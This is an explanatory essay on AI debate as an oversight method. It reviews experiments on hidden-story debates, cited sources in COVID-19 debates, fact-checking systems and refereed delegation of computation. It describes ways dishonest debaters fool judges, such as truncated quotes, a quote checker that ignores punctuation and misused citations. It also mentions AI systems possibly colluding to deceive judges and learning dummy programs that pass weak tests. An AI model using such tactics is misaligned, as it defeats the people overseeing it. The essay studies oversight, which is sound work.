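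In a consultancy on the same question, the consultant used the same line to argue for the wrong answer. When the judge asked what the other side would cite, the consultant quoted part of the report that the Cubans were under arrest but ended the quote just before their complaint, saying it lacked the quoting space to continue. This judge suspected that something was missing but still chose the wrong answer, with 60% confidence.

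Certified quotes helped much less when two copies of GPT-4 debated the question. Both sides quoted the same two passages, Pashkov's remark and the discovery of the invoice, and each claimed they supported its own answer. The judge started at 60% confidence in the correct answer, based on a hunch about how governments behave. After a long exchange, the judge called the debate circular and stopped at 65%. As in the dispute over the brown patch, the debaters disagreed about how to interpret evidence they both accepted.

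### Language models as debaters

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got positive results with language models as debaters. Their debates had three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument, or 300 for a consultant. To make the debaters persuasive, they had the model write sixteen versions of each argument. A second model, which had not read the story, kept the one most likely to convince a judge.

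Their quote check is a short program. The debater puts tags around the words it quotes, and the program searches the story for a match that is exact apart from punctuation and capitalization. It labels the quote as verified if it finds one and as unverified if it doesn't. It does nothing to quotations without tags. Judges were instructed to trust only verified quotes, but language-model judges sometimes believed the others. Since the program ignores punctuation, a debater could presumably turn a character's question into a statement and still get the verified label.

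| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate | Whole story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% |

The last figure for people comes from earlier readers of QuALITY's hard questions. Khan and colleagues expect it to be too low for their own set, from which they had removed doubtful questions. The first column measures how well the judge could guess without help. The model did no better than a coin flip, so it probably didn't remember the stories from its training. People did slightly better, perhaps because the wording of an answer sometimes gives it away.

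Khan and colleagues then tested how much the quotes contributed. With GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge, they compared arguments without quotes, quotes without arguments, and both together. Removing the quotes made the judge less accurate in both debate and consultancy, because the side with the wrong answer could lie more easily. Removing the arguments made the judge much more accurate than when it had both, because free text of any kind helped the side that was lying. The researchers kept the arguments because they make a transcript easier for people to follow and real uses of debate would probably include them.

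With the same story, question and judge, the verdict follows the story more closely when quotes make up more of the transcript. This comparison is the closest these experiments come to varying how much of the story the judge can see. Khan and colleagues say their results hold only where debaters can provide verified evidence. Without it, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different plot, and a judge who had never read the story could not tell.

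The human judges seem to have understood this. Of the sixteen who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotes. Their errors had similar causes to those at New York University. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not extract the key evidence, and in 67% of the failed debates, the honest side had chosen its quotes badly. Often the honest model never used a sentence from the story that clearly proved the right answer or disproved one of the liar's claims.

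As Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive, judges became more accurate, because the extra skill helped the side with the correct answer more. Making consultants more persuasive had the opposite effect. The researchers measured persuasiveness by how often a judge sided with a debater, which can be done without knowing the correct answers. If the debate result held in general, developers could get truthful answers by training debaters to win.

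There are reasons to doubt that it would. The models' earlier training favoured honesty, and they tended to concede when they had to defend a false answer. Khan and colleagues chose QuALITY partly because models conceded less often on it, since a long story usually contains something quotable for the wrong side too. They also persuaded their judges by picking the best of sixteen attempts, which is a milder method than training a model to persuade.

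Arnesen and colleagues did train debaters in 2024, again on QuALITY. Their models debated copies of themselves, and the training reinforced the arguments that a separately trained judge preferred. According to a summary in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), this raised judge accuracy by about 4%. The result is in the same direction as Khan and colleagues', but the gain is modest and doesn't show what much heavier training would do.

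### How much of the gain comes from hiding the story

In two earlier papers on QuALITY, both published in 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that neither single-turn nor two-turn debate helped people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Their judges could look through the story for 90 seconds, and the debaters gave one argument each, with at most one rebuttal.

Michael and colleagues offer three possible reasons why their experiment turned out differently. Their debates had no fixed length, so a liar always had to expect another reply. Their judges could ask questions. Their judges also had no access to the story, whereas a judge with 90 seconds to skim it may learn more from skimming than from the debaters.

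Khan and colleagues' results make the second reason less likely, because their human judges were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters or only read a finished transcript. The first reason also looks weaker, since their debates always lasted three rounds and model judges did best after one or two. This leaves the hidden story as the most plausible explanation, though the comparison is loose because Parrish and colleagues used human debaters and a different selection of questions.

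Experiments without a hidden text support the same conclusion. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judge could read in full. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, they found that when nothing was hidden, debate was not significantly better than asking the weaker judge directly. Khan and colleagues had similar results in preliminary work, in which the same model debated and judged with the same information. Debate beat the model's unaided answers on only one of ten standard tests.

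Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) conclude from this history in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that if debate's advantage shrinks once the judge can see the passage, some of that advantage came from finding evidence for the judge. Debate may not have made the judge any better at checking an argument. For this reason, they show the judge the whole problem in their own experiments on code and logic puzzles.

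Finding evidence is still useful when the source is too long for the judge to read, but it matters who finds it. Consultants gave their judges more of the story than debaters did, yet their judges were misled more often, so two searchers with opposite interests seem to do better than one who may be dishonest. Comparing debate with a neutral assistant that looks up the relevant passages would be a harder test. Neither Michael and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues included one. The success of quotes without arguments suggests that such an assistant might do well, at least for a model judge.

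Later experiments have used the hidden story for other purposes or dropped it. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) applied a form of artificial evolution to debating strategies on QuALITY questions. The judge saw only the transcript, so that the outcome would depend more on the debaters' reasoning. That aim is reasonable, but it differs from making the outcome depend on the story. Hiding the text forces the judge to rely on the debaters, and certified quotes limit what the debaters can do with that reliance. The arguments-only version of Khan and colleagues hid the text but had no certified quotes, and its judges did worse.

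*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* removed the hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028), while consultancy made no significant difference. So people can benefit from debate without a hidden text. Their initial accuracy was low, however, because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a false belief about the topic, and their final accuracy was far below the 88% that Khan and colleagues report. The tasks are too different to say how much of the gap comes from the lack of certified quotes.

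The researchers dropped the hidden text because they wanted debaters who were more capable than the judge in a broad sense, including at persuasion, whereas a secret document only gives them more information. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* similarly notes that hiding information leaves the judge's ability to reason intact. A judge who hasn't read "The Cool War" can still understand any sentence quoted from it, but may not understand a quote from an advanced physics paper.

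In new experiments with hidden stories, the judge model may also have been trained on those stories. QuALITY's science fiction is in the public domain, and Michael and colleagues warned in 2023 that GPT-4's training data probably included it. This doesn't matter for debaters, which are supposed to have access to the story, but a judge could answer from the plot and ignore the debate. If a model judge scored well above 50% from the question alone, that would suggest it had been trained on the stories. The judge that Khan and colleagues tested did not score that high.

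Debate with certified quotes also assumes that the debaters oppose each other. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which includes QuALITY among its debate tasks, cautions that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. Certified quotes offer little protection against this. If neither debater reveals the sentence about the law in "Muck Man", every quote in the transcript can be genuine and the judge will still be wrong.

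### The question writer's answer

A debate about a story also needs someone to decide the correct answer. Michael and colleagues used the answer the question writer had marked, and told the judges and debaters so. Strictly speaking, the debates were therefore about what the question writer had in mind.

This usually makes no difference, but it did in a debate about a story called "Rx", in which a Red Doctor and a Green Doctor visit a sick planet. The judge had to decide whether the doctors' specialties were "Blood, Brain" or "Unknown". One debater used certified quotes to prove that both answers were wrong, because the doctors practise medicine and surgery. This debater still had to defend one of the answers, so it speculated about what the question writer had in mind. The Red Doctor handles blood tests, so perhaps the writer had contrasted blood with brain. The opponent replied that nothing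 in the story connects the Green Doctor with brains. The judge, who admitted to being deeply confused, gave "Unknown" 60%, which counted as a correct verdict.

Michael and colleagues tagged 13% of the failed debates, about three, as bad questions, meaning that the question rested on a false assumption or its official answer was plainly wrong. Such questions were more common in the data as a whole than this suggests. When debaters rated the official answers, they called 10% completely open to argument and another 3% doubtful or wrong, hence the ceiling of about 92.5%. Faulty questions account for some of the verdicts that counted as errors, and "Rx" shows that they can also produce verdicts that count as correct although the story contradicts them.

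Khan and colleagues filtered their questions more strictly, keeping only those for which every unhurried reader had chosen the official answer and agreed that the question was clear and answerable. The agreement of several readers is a better standard than the opinion of one writer. But this filter also removes the questions on which careful readers disagree, so an accuracy of 88% is little evidence of how debate would handle them. Even after the filtering, the correct answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotes in 26% of the failed debates, and required large inferences beyond the text in 14%.

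In ordinary use, no question writer has marked a correct answer. If a user asks an AI system why Pashkov sold the ammunition, the right reply may depend on whether the user wants his stated reason, his real plan or the effect of the sale on the plot. Michael and colleagues think debaters would need to know which of these the user wants, or be able to ask, before committing to an answer. They add that this creates a new risk of manipulation, because a debater could talk the user into a version of the question that makes its answer easier to defend.

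## Sources cited from the open web

Debaters who argue about the real world can quote web pages, but when software confirms such a quote, it shows only that somebody published those words. That person may have been mistaken or dishonest, or may have copied them from someone else. A confirmed quote proves much more in a debate about a story like "Muck Man", because the text is complete before the debate begins and what the narrator states is normally true in the story by definition. The judge then only has to work out what follows from the quote.

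In the covered coin example, the debaters can now show the judge a note that reads "tails". Neither debater forged the note, but its writer may never have looked at the coin.

### Four checks on a citation

Checking a citation means checking that the source exists, that it contains the cited words, that those words support the claim, and that the claim is true.

Software can perform the first check by opening the link, although a paywall can make a real page look missing. It can perform the second by searching the page for the quoted words, but only if the debater quotes verbatim. The third check needs judgement from someone who understands both the passage and the claim. A language model can attempt it but may get it wrong. The fourth needs evidence from outside the source.

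*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) introduced GopherCite, an early language model trained to quote its sources. GopherCite wrote its quotes in a special format so that a program could confirm they were verbatim, and people rated whether the quotes supported the answer. These steps cover the second and third checks. GopherCite had no opponent, and it could decline to answer when its confidence was low.

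In one session from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, a citation passes two of the checks and fails the other two. An AI consultant had to argue against the true claim that the virus behind COVID-19 belongs to the same species as the virus behind the 2002–2003 SARS outbreak. The consultant cited *The species Severe acute respiratory syndrome-related coronavirus*, by Gorbalenya, Baker and colleagues (2020), in which the committee that classifies coronaviruses named the new virus. According to the consultant, the committee had put the two viruses in separate clades (branches of the family tree), so they were not the same species.

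| Check | Who can perform it | Result for the consultant's citation |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Software | Pass: the link leads to the committee's paper |
| It contains the cited words | Software | Pass: "sister clade" is in the abstract |
| The words support the claim | Someone who understands the passage | Fail: two branches can belong to one species |
| The claim is true | Someone with further evidence | Fail: the committee's analysis put the new virus in the existing SARS species |

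The AI judge asked twice for specific evidence from the committee. The consultant repeated the point about clades, and the judge accepted the false answer. An opponent could have refuted that answer by quoting the same paper's statement that the virus "is assigned to an existing species".

In this case, even the last check relies on an authority. The committee used its own genetic criteria to compare the new virus with 2,505 other coronaviruses, and Gorbalenya and colleagues note that virus species are generally seen as man-made constructs. Someone who rejected the criteria could therefore reject the answer.

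Another consultant, assigned to deny that men were less likely than women to take precautions against the virus, cited a journal study and a survey without giving a title or a link for either, so its evidence could not pass the first check. When the AI judge asked for details, the consultant gave sample sizes of over 2,000 and over 3,000, and the judge again accepted the false answer. The two studies may or may not exist. A rule to ignore citations without a working link would have excluded both.

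### Debating COVID-19 claims with cited sources

These sessions come from an experiment that mainly tested human judges. The researchers recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics, who believed the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks don't work. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. OpenAI's GPT-4o played both debaters, or the single consultant, for three rounds, and the judge could ask questions.

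The debaters could cite sources from the top fifteen Google results for each claim, which the researchers had collected in advance, but did not search the web themselves. The researchers often had to search unreliable sites specifically to find pages that supported the false version of a claim. GPT-4o then expanded the short search extracts into longer passages for the debaters to use. The researchers took care to keep these passages accurate, but even an exact quote from one could contain words that were not on the original page.

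The judges knew only what the debaters told them about the sources, which they could not access themselves. In a parallel experiment, some of the AI judges were told to count evidence as verified if it came with a link, which is a weaker test than any of the four checks.

| Judge's prior view | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
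| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate ended ten points ahead of consultancy overall (p < 0.01), though the difference among skeptics was not significant. When a consultant with sources to cite argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge gave up that answer in 51% of sessions.

The ten-point difference probably overstates the effect of having an opponent. All 68 judges took part in the consultancies, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and perhaps more careful. Their accuracy before the debates was only slightly higher, but that reflects their knowledge of COVID-19, not their ability to evaluate arguments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*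 avoided the practice effect by giving each participant a single debate.

Mainstream and skeptical judges had similar final scores, but they were only about two points apart before the debates too. Their general views on COVID-19 seem to have had little effect on how often they were right about these specific claims, so debate had little difference to remove. The similar final scores therefore don't show that debate made the verdict independent of the judge. The two groups could also have been equally accurate while giving different answers to the same claims.

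The researchers repeated the experiment with 184 claims about climate change, using only AI judges. Debate again gave steadier results than consultancy, which helped judges when the consultant was right and badly misled them when it was wrong. Accuracy on this set is hard to interpret because 146 of the claims were true, so a judge who always answered "true" would be right 79% of the time.

### Fact-checking systems that debate retrieved evidence

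Researchers who build automatic fact-checkers also use debate, mainly to deal with sources that disagree. *Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system without debate that had to check whether 52% of Nigeria's population lives in urban areas. The system retrieved a recent source that gave 52% and an old one that gave 36% for 2008, and rejected the claim because of the old one. A debater assigned to defend the claim would have a reason to point out the dates.

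He and colleagues built their own system, DebateCV, which gives two debaters the same evidence and has a third model, the moderator, decide. They tested it on 500 claims from fact-checking organisations. It improved accuracy over existing methods by 3.0% when the evidence came from human fact-checkers, and by 1.8% when a program had retrieved it from the web. Some of this gain may come from training rather than debate, because they also trained the moderator on example debates after finding that it struggled with complex claims.

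Other systems give the debaters different evidence. In *Exploring Health Misinformation Detection with Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), one debater opens with the supporting evidence and the other with the refuting evidence. *Tool-MAD* (2026) has one debater search a fixed collection of documents while the other searches the live web, and both can write new queries each round. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) assigns each debater a single document and has another model combine their conclusions.

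Shared evidence makes misquotation easier to catch, since the opponent also has the cited passage. Separate searches can find evidence that one search would miss, but then each debater must be able to open the other's sources. Tool-MAD also gives its judge scores for how faithful and relevant each debater's answers were. The judge decides only if the debaters fail to agree, so the game is not the zero-sum debate that Irving and colleagues proposed.

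The systems also differ in the verdicts they allow. The health debates must eventually end in "support" or "refute", whereas Tool-MAD can conclude that there is not enough information. That option matters on the open web because both sides may have found only poor sources, and a judge who must still pick a side will do so on style or prior belief.

He and colleagues trained only the moderator. They instructed the debaters to argue for a side but didn't train them with rewards for winning, so the results don't show which sources debaters would choose after such training.

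### How often AI citations fail

Even systems with no incentive to mislead often cite sources that don't support their claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 language models search the web and write cited reports on 130 research questions. They tested whether each link worked, whether the page was relevant, and whether it supported the specific facts in the text.

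| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The easy checks on links are therefore a poor guide to whether the sources support the text. GPT-5.4 had the best links of these five models, but its sources supported the text less than half of the time. Raising the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150 made the problem worse, reducing the share of supported citations from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

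The method may overcount failures. It counted a citation at the end of a passage as applying to every preceding sentence without its own, although the model that wrote the passage may have meant it only for the last one. The grader was a language model that had to mark uncertain cases as failures. Onweller and colleagues calibrated it by reviewing only 50 to 100 of its judgements by hand.

Other measurements vary a lot. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark by Du and colleagues in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On another benchmark, built from users' questions to the search company Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from Du and colleagues' benchmark, so differences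 in grading probably explain part of the gap between their results and Du's.

These error rates make it difficult to punish false citations in a debate. In the cat-or-dog game, one proven lie loses the debate. But a debater who gives ten citations at Claude Opus 4.5's error rate will get two or three wrong without intending to deceive. If one bad citation lost the debate, honest debaters would often lose, and the safest strategy would be to cite almost nothing. But if the judge merely ignores bad citations, a dishonest debater risks little by trying them. A debater trained against an opponent who checks citations might learn to cite more carefully, but these measurements don't test that.

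### When the source becomes the question

Suppose Alice cites a page that passes the first three checks, and Bob replies that the page is unreliable. The page's reliability is now a new question in the debate, and Alice may cite a second page to defend the first.

A planted page, published so that others will cite it, can cause this kind of dispute. The page exists and contains the quoted words, which support the claim because the author wrote them for that purpose. Alice may not know that the page was planted. Automating the first two checks doesn't protect against this, and neither does asking a judge whether the passage supports the claim.

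A planted page's style may not reveal that it was planted, either. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a language model wrote false passages and rewrote them in eight styles. When another model read them before answering a question, the style only modestly affected its error rate.

Circular citation can also make pages that all repeat one original look like separate evidence. Suppose a judge starts at 50% on a claim and thinks a certain kind of source is four times as likely to report the claim if the claim is true as if it is false. One such source raises the probability of the claim to 80%, and three independent sources raise it to 98.5%. If two of the three copied the first, the probability should stay at 80%, but a judge who sees only the links can't tell that they did.

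Something like this may have happened in a COVID-19 debate about whether men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure to the virus. The dataset labels this claim false. The honest debater argued that men's antibodies decline faster, citing a study from the Institut Pasteur in France and saying that a study from Brunel University supported it. In a consultancy on the same claim, the consultant cited the same Brunel page for "a French study". If that was the Pasteur study, the honest debater counted one study twice.

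Its opponent did not notice. The opponent had also made a mistake, citing research at Cardiff Metropolitan University to say that men produced three times more antibodies than women. The consultant in the other session had cited the same page, but gave the figure only for cases without symptoms. The honest debater never mentioned this restriction and conceded that men may produce more antibodies at first. The judge, who had leaned towards "false" with 53% confidence, switched to "true" with 78% and wrote that the debater arguing for the claim won "hands down".

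An opponent can expose a bad source, but both debaters failed to in this debate. An analysis of the experiment's arguments suggests that debaters more often answered a citation with another citation than by examining the first. Two language models looked for persuasion strategies and agreed that about 67% of debates made substantial use of conflicting evidence. They found encouragement to question the logic, evidence and sources behind a belief in only 25% to 28%.

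Having an opponent still seems to have helped. Mainstream judges went from a correct answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Part of this difference may come from the selection of better judges, and the study doesn't separate the benefit of exposing bad sources from that of hearing contrary evidence.

*Beyond Detection* (2025) tested a system that debates retrieved evidence and then explains its verdict to users. Its explanations were about as persuasive as those of human experts when the verdict was right, but explanations of wrong verdicts could reinforce users' misconceptions even if users also saw an accurate explanation by a person.

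Sources can also conflict without anyone being dishonest or careless. Another consultant in the COVID-19 experiment had to deny that air conditioning had carried droplets containing the virus. It cited *COVID-19 Outbreak Associated with Air Conditioning in Restaurant, Guangzhou, China, 2020*, by Lu, Gu and colleagues (2020), who traced ten cases to one restaurant. The consultant said the direction of the airflow had spread the virus, "not the air conditioning itself". The human judge went from 75% confidence in the right answer to 100% in the wrong one. An opponent could have quoted the study's conclusion that air-conditioned ventilation had prompted the transmission.

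But the consultant could then have questioned the study, as Rule (2020) did in a published letter. She objected that the text and diagram were inconsistent about where the air conditioner's parts were, and that diners might have infected each other by touching the same surfaces or using the restroom at the same time. Lu and Yang (2020) replied that the air inlet and outlet were both above the same table, so the text and diagram were consistent. A visit to the restaurant could settle where the parts were, but not how the diners had moved around months earlier. Lu and colleagues also acknowledge that they ran no experiment to simulate the airborne spread. Even if every quotation in this exchange is accurate, a judge would still have to decide how much ten cases prove.

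An argument about reliability must eventually rest on either a record the judge can inspect, such as the dates on the two sources about Nigeria, or a publisher the judge already trusts. The restaurant study appeared in a journal of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which may be enough for a judge with mainstream views on COVID-19. But a judge who thinks the health authorities are wrong about vaccines and masks may ask why they should believe the agency's journal.

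## Disputes settled by running code

A judge who has a program and its input can run it to check what it returns, without having to trust a publisher. But if two debaters with large computers report different results from a month-long computation, a judge with a laptop can't repeat it to see who is right. Debate can narrow the disagreement to one small step, which is all the judge then has to run.

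### Halving a disagreement

The prime-counting game of Irving and colleagues works this way, as an example with the numbers up to 100 shows. There are 25 primes in that range, 15 up to 50 and 10 above. Alice claims 26. She has to split that total between the two halves, so she says 15 and 11. Bob knows there are only 10 primes above 50 and challenges that half. Alice then has to split her 11 in the same way.

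| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits her count | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 | 15 in 1–50, 11 in 51–100 | 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 | 6 in 51–75, 5 in 76–100 | 76–100 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 | 2 in 76–88, 3 in 89–100 | 89–100 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 | 2 in 89–94, 1 in 95–100 | 89–94 |
| 89–94 | 2 | 1 | 2 in 89–91, 0 in 92–94 | 89–91 |
| 89–91 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 89–90, 1 in 91 | 91 |

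After six halvings, Alice is left claiming that 91 is prime. The judge finds that 91 = 7 × 13, and Alice loses. Ranges with an odd number of members don't split evenly, so another route might take seven halvings. It would never take more, because 2⁷ is greater than 100.

Alice picked her splits so that the game would end on a number that looks prime. She could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but she couldn't remove it.

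Doubling the range adds only one halving. For numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, the judge follows a hundred halvings and tests one number, whereas the best direct method that Irving and colleagues cite takes on the order of 2⁵⁰ steps, about a million billion. The debaters still have to do that work, because Alice needs the counts to answer the question and Bob needs them to know which half to challenge.

Debaters can also halve a process that runs in sequence, such as a simulation. Alice states the result after n steps and the state after n/2 steps. If Bob disputes the result but accepts her midpoint, the error is in the second half. If he rejects the midpoint, there is an error in the first half. They keep halving the disputed part until they agree on the state before a single step and disagree on the state after it. The judge then carries out that step. Irving and colleagues note in a footnote that this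 works only for deterministic simulations. If a step involves a random draw, two honest debaters can start from the same state and arrive at different ones.

### Refereed delegation

Computer scientists had used this idea for cloud computing before anyone proposed it for AI debate. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) describes a client with a weak computer who sends the same job to several servers. If the servers return different results, they narrow their disagreement to one step, and the client runs that step to settle the dispute. The client gets the correct answer as long as at least one server is honest, whereas a majority vote would need most of them to be honest. The number of rounds grows logarithmically with the length of the computation. The researchers built a prototype called Quin for ordinary Windows programs and tested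 it on commercial cloud servers. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) adds a one-round version for a narrower class of computations.

A computer's full memory is too large to send at every step, so the servers send a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the data. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice find two sets of data with the same fingerprint. Sending a hash therefore commits a server to one version of its memory. It can't change that version after seeing which step its opponent attacks, as the dishonest debater did with the iceberg. To reveal part of its memory later, the server uses a Merkle tree, in which each hash is computed from the two hashes below it. The hashes along one branch are enough to prove that a piece of data belongs to the version the server committed to.

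Blockchain developers use refereed delegation to move work off Ethereum, a public network where computation is expensive because many computers repeat it. Arbitrum processes transactions elsewhere and posts only claims about the results to Ethereum. If nobody challenges a claim within 6.4 days, Ethereum accepts it. Arbitrum's *BoLD* describes the dispute system that has handled challenges since February 2025:

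1. The parties halve a range of up to 2²⁶ blocks of transactions until they find the first block on which they disagree.
2. Within that block, they halve up to 2¹⁹ large steps until one remains.
3. They halve the 2²³ small steps that make up this large step.
4. A program on Ethereum executes the single remaining step and declares a winner.

The referee can settle a dispute about a computation of up to 2⁶⁸ steps (around 300 billion billion) by running just one of those steps.

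Arbitrum uses money in place of the debaters' rewards. Anyone who posts a claim about its main network must deposit 3,600 ether, Ethereum's currency, and loses it if the claim turns out to be false. The winner doesn't receive most of the loser's deposit, so the game isn't zero-sum. According to Arbitrum, a large prize could encourage people to stage disputes against themselves, or make honest parties compete with each other needlessly. The deposit is a burden on honest challengers, so Arbitrum lets several people pool their money to defend a claim.

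The referee's answer is only as reliable as the program that executes the last step. Arbitrum compiles its source code twice, once to run fast in daily use and once for disputes. If a bug made the two versions behave differently, an honest party could report exactly what its computer returned and still lose the dispute.

An honest party also has to be able to reply in time. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) estimates that it may need to send around 60 transactions, which an attacker could try to keep out by buying up the space in Ethereum's blocks. The dispute window lasts about 50,000 blocks. In roughly 1,000 of these, default software chooses the transactions, so the attacker would have to outbid the defender for almost the entire block. That is expensive, but the paper estimates that around $10 billion in assets is at stake. *Fraud Proofs Are Broken* argues that Arbitrum's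 system and its two main rivals all have weaknesses, although each aims to let anyone with an ordinary computer defend a true claim.

### Checking how a model was trained

Companies often pay others to train or run their AI models. A lazy provider could stop training early, and a malicious one could hide a backdoor in the model. *opML* (2024) treats such a job as an ordinary program and has a blockchain execute the one disputed instruction. This method was designed for ordinary processors and is inefficient for neural networks, which fill many gigabytes of memory and run many of their operations in parallel on graphics processors (GPUs). *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts refereed delegation to neural networks.

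Suppose two providers train the same model for 8,000 steps and return different results. Under Verde, each has saved 20 checkpoints of the model's state during training. They send hashes of these checkpoints to a referee, who finds the first pair that differ, which narrows the dispute to 400 steps. The providers repeat those 400 steps with closer checkpoints to narrow it to 20, then repeat the 20 to find the single step where they first diverged. Verde uses many checkpoints per round instead of halving the range because hashes are so small that sending a few dozen at once is quicker.

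In this example, each provider repeats 420 of the 8,000 steps, or about 5%. With 100 checkpoints at each level, each would repeat about 1%, but storing the checkpoints of an 8-billion-parameter model would take a few terabytes instead of a few hundred gigabytes.

A single training step is still too much computation for a weak referee. The step consists of many operations, such as multiplying two matrices, so the providers next send hashes that cover each operation's inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation where the hashes differ and compares the providers' two records of it.

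- If the providers disagree about which operation should come next, the referee looks it up in the client's specification.
- If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it to the checkpoint or the earlier operation that it came from.
- If they agree on the inputs but not on the output, the referee has to run the operation.

Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the resources needed for the whole step. The providers can also split a large operation into smaller ones. The providers cannot change their claims between the two phases, because the hash of each checkpoint is computed from the hashes of the operations that led to it.

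This would fail if two honest providers got different results, which often happens on different hardware. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. Imagine a machine that keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, then adds the second 4 and rounds down to 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010. GPUs split long sums into parts and add the parts in different orders, so two GPUs can produce results that differ in the last digits. The hashes then differ, and the referee would accuse an honest provider of cheating.

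Arun and colleagues wrote a library, RepOps, that makes every machine do the additions in the same order. In a matrix multiplication, different processors can still work on different entries of the result, but the additions for each entry happen in sequence. This makes models run more slowly than with the usual software, and they measured the slowdown for several models.

| GPU | Model (parameters) | Extra time to run it | Extra time to train it |
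|---|---|---|---|
| T4, 16 GB | DistilBERT (66 million) | 74% | 258% |
| T4, 16 GB | Llama (1 billion) | 218% | 374% |
| A100, 40 GB | DistilBERT (66 million) | 84% | 312% |
| A100, 40 GB | Llama (1 billion) | 58% | 67% |
| A100, 80 GB | Llama (8 billion) | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

The client also pays for at least two providers, so training the 1-billion-parameter model costs about 3.3 times as much as normal on an A100 and 9.5 times as much on a T4. The alternative is a cryptographic proof of the whole computation, which requires no second provider but takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as the computation itself. Proving a single training step of a 125-million-parameter network takes about 15 minutes.

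Verde is not ready for the largest models. RepOps handles only 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU, while developers commonly train with less precise arithmetic across many GPUs. Arun and colleagues expect the same approach to work across several GPUs, but they have not built it.

Arbitrum and Verde depend on similar conditions. The parties agree on the program before the dispute starts, and everyone has the same inputs. Each step must give the same result whoever runs it, which is harder to guarantee when a person or an instrument supplies the answer. At least one participant must be honest and able to respond. If every provider in Verde cheats in a different way, the referee exposes all but one and accepts the remaining provider's result.

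Where these conditions hold, the verdict depends very little on the judge. Any referee who can multiply two matrices correctly will side with the same provider. But the verdict covers only what the agreed program returns. For example, Verde can show that a provider trained a model on the specified data, but not whether the data were any good.

### What a test shows about a program

Many disputes about software are about whether the program itself is correct. Suppose Alice writes a program to recognise primes. It labels any number above 5 as prime unless the number is divisible by 2, 3 or 5. She tests it on every number from 2 to 40, and all 39 answers are correct. Bob asks the judge to try 49. The program returns "prime", but the judge can multiply 7 by 7 to confirm that the program is wrong.

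The one failure refutes Alice's claim that the program is correct, but the 39 successes didn't prove it. The question "Are all features 1?" in Kovařík and Carey's model has the same asymmetry, because a debater can prove the answer is no by revealing a single 0 but must reveal every feature to prove it is yes. A debater attacking a faulty program therefore has an advantage if they can find an input that makes it fail.

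Bob's refutation also relies on everyone knowing what a prime is. Descriptions of practical programs are seldom so clear, which causes trouble in BigCodeBench, a popular collection of 1,140 programming tasks with about six tests each. Elasky and colleagues had language models debate the tasks, then had other models read the debates and look for problems in the descriptions and tests. This process flagged 646 tasks, or 57%.

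| Problem | Number found |
|---|---|
| The description has more than one reasonable reading | 552 |
| The test crashes or demands something impossible | 358 |
| The test accepts trivial or dummy programs | 243 |
| The description contradicts itself or gets the inputs or outputs wrong | 72 |
| The description gives away part of the solution | 6 |

In one task, the program has to return a series whose length is the number of days in a date range, counting both ends. For 1 to 10 January the length should be 10, but the test subtracts the first date from the last and requires 9. Both debaters wrote programs that returned a series of length 10, and the judge accepted them, but they failed the test. Another test requires three files in the same folder to be named "txt", which no file system allows, so programs that give each file a different name fail.

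Weak tests create the opposite problem, because a model trained to pass them could learn to submit dummy programs. The table doesn't show whether any model has done so.

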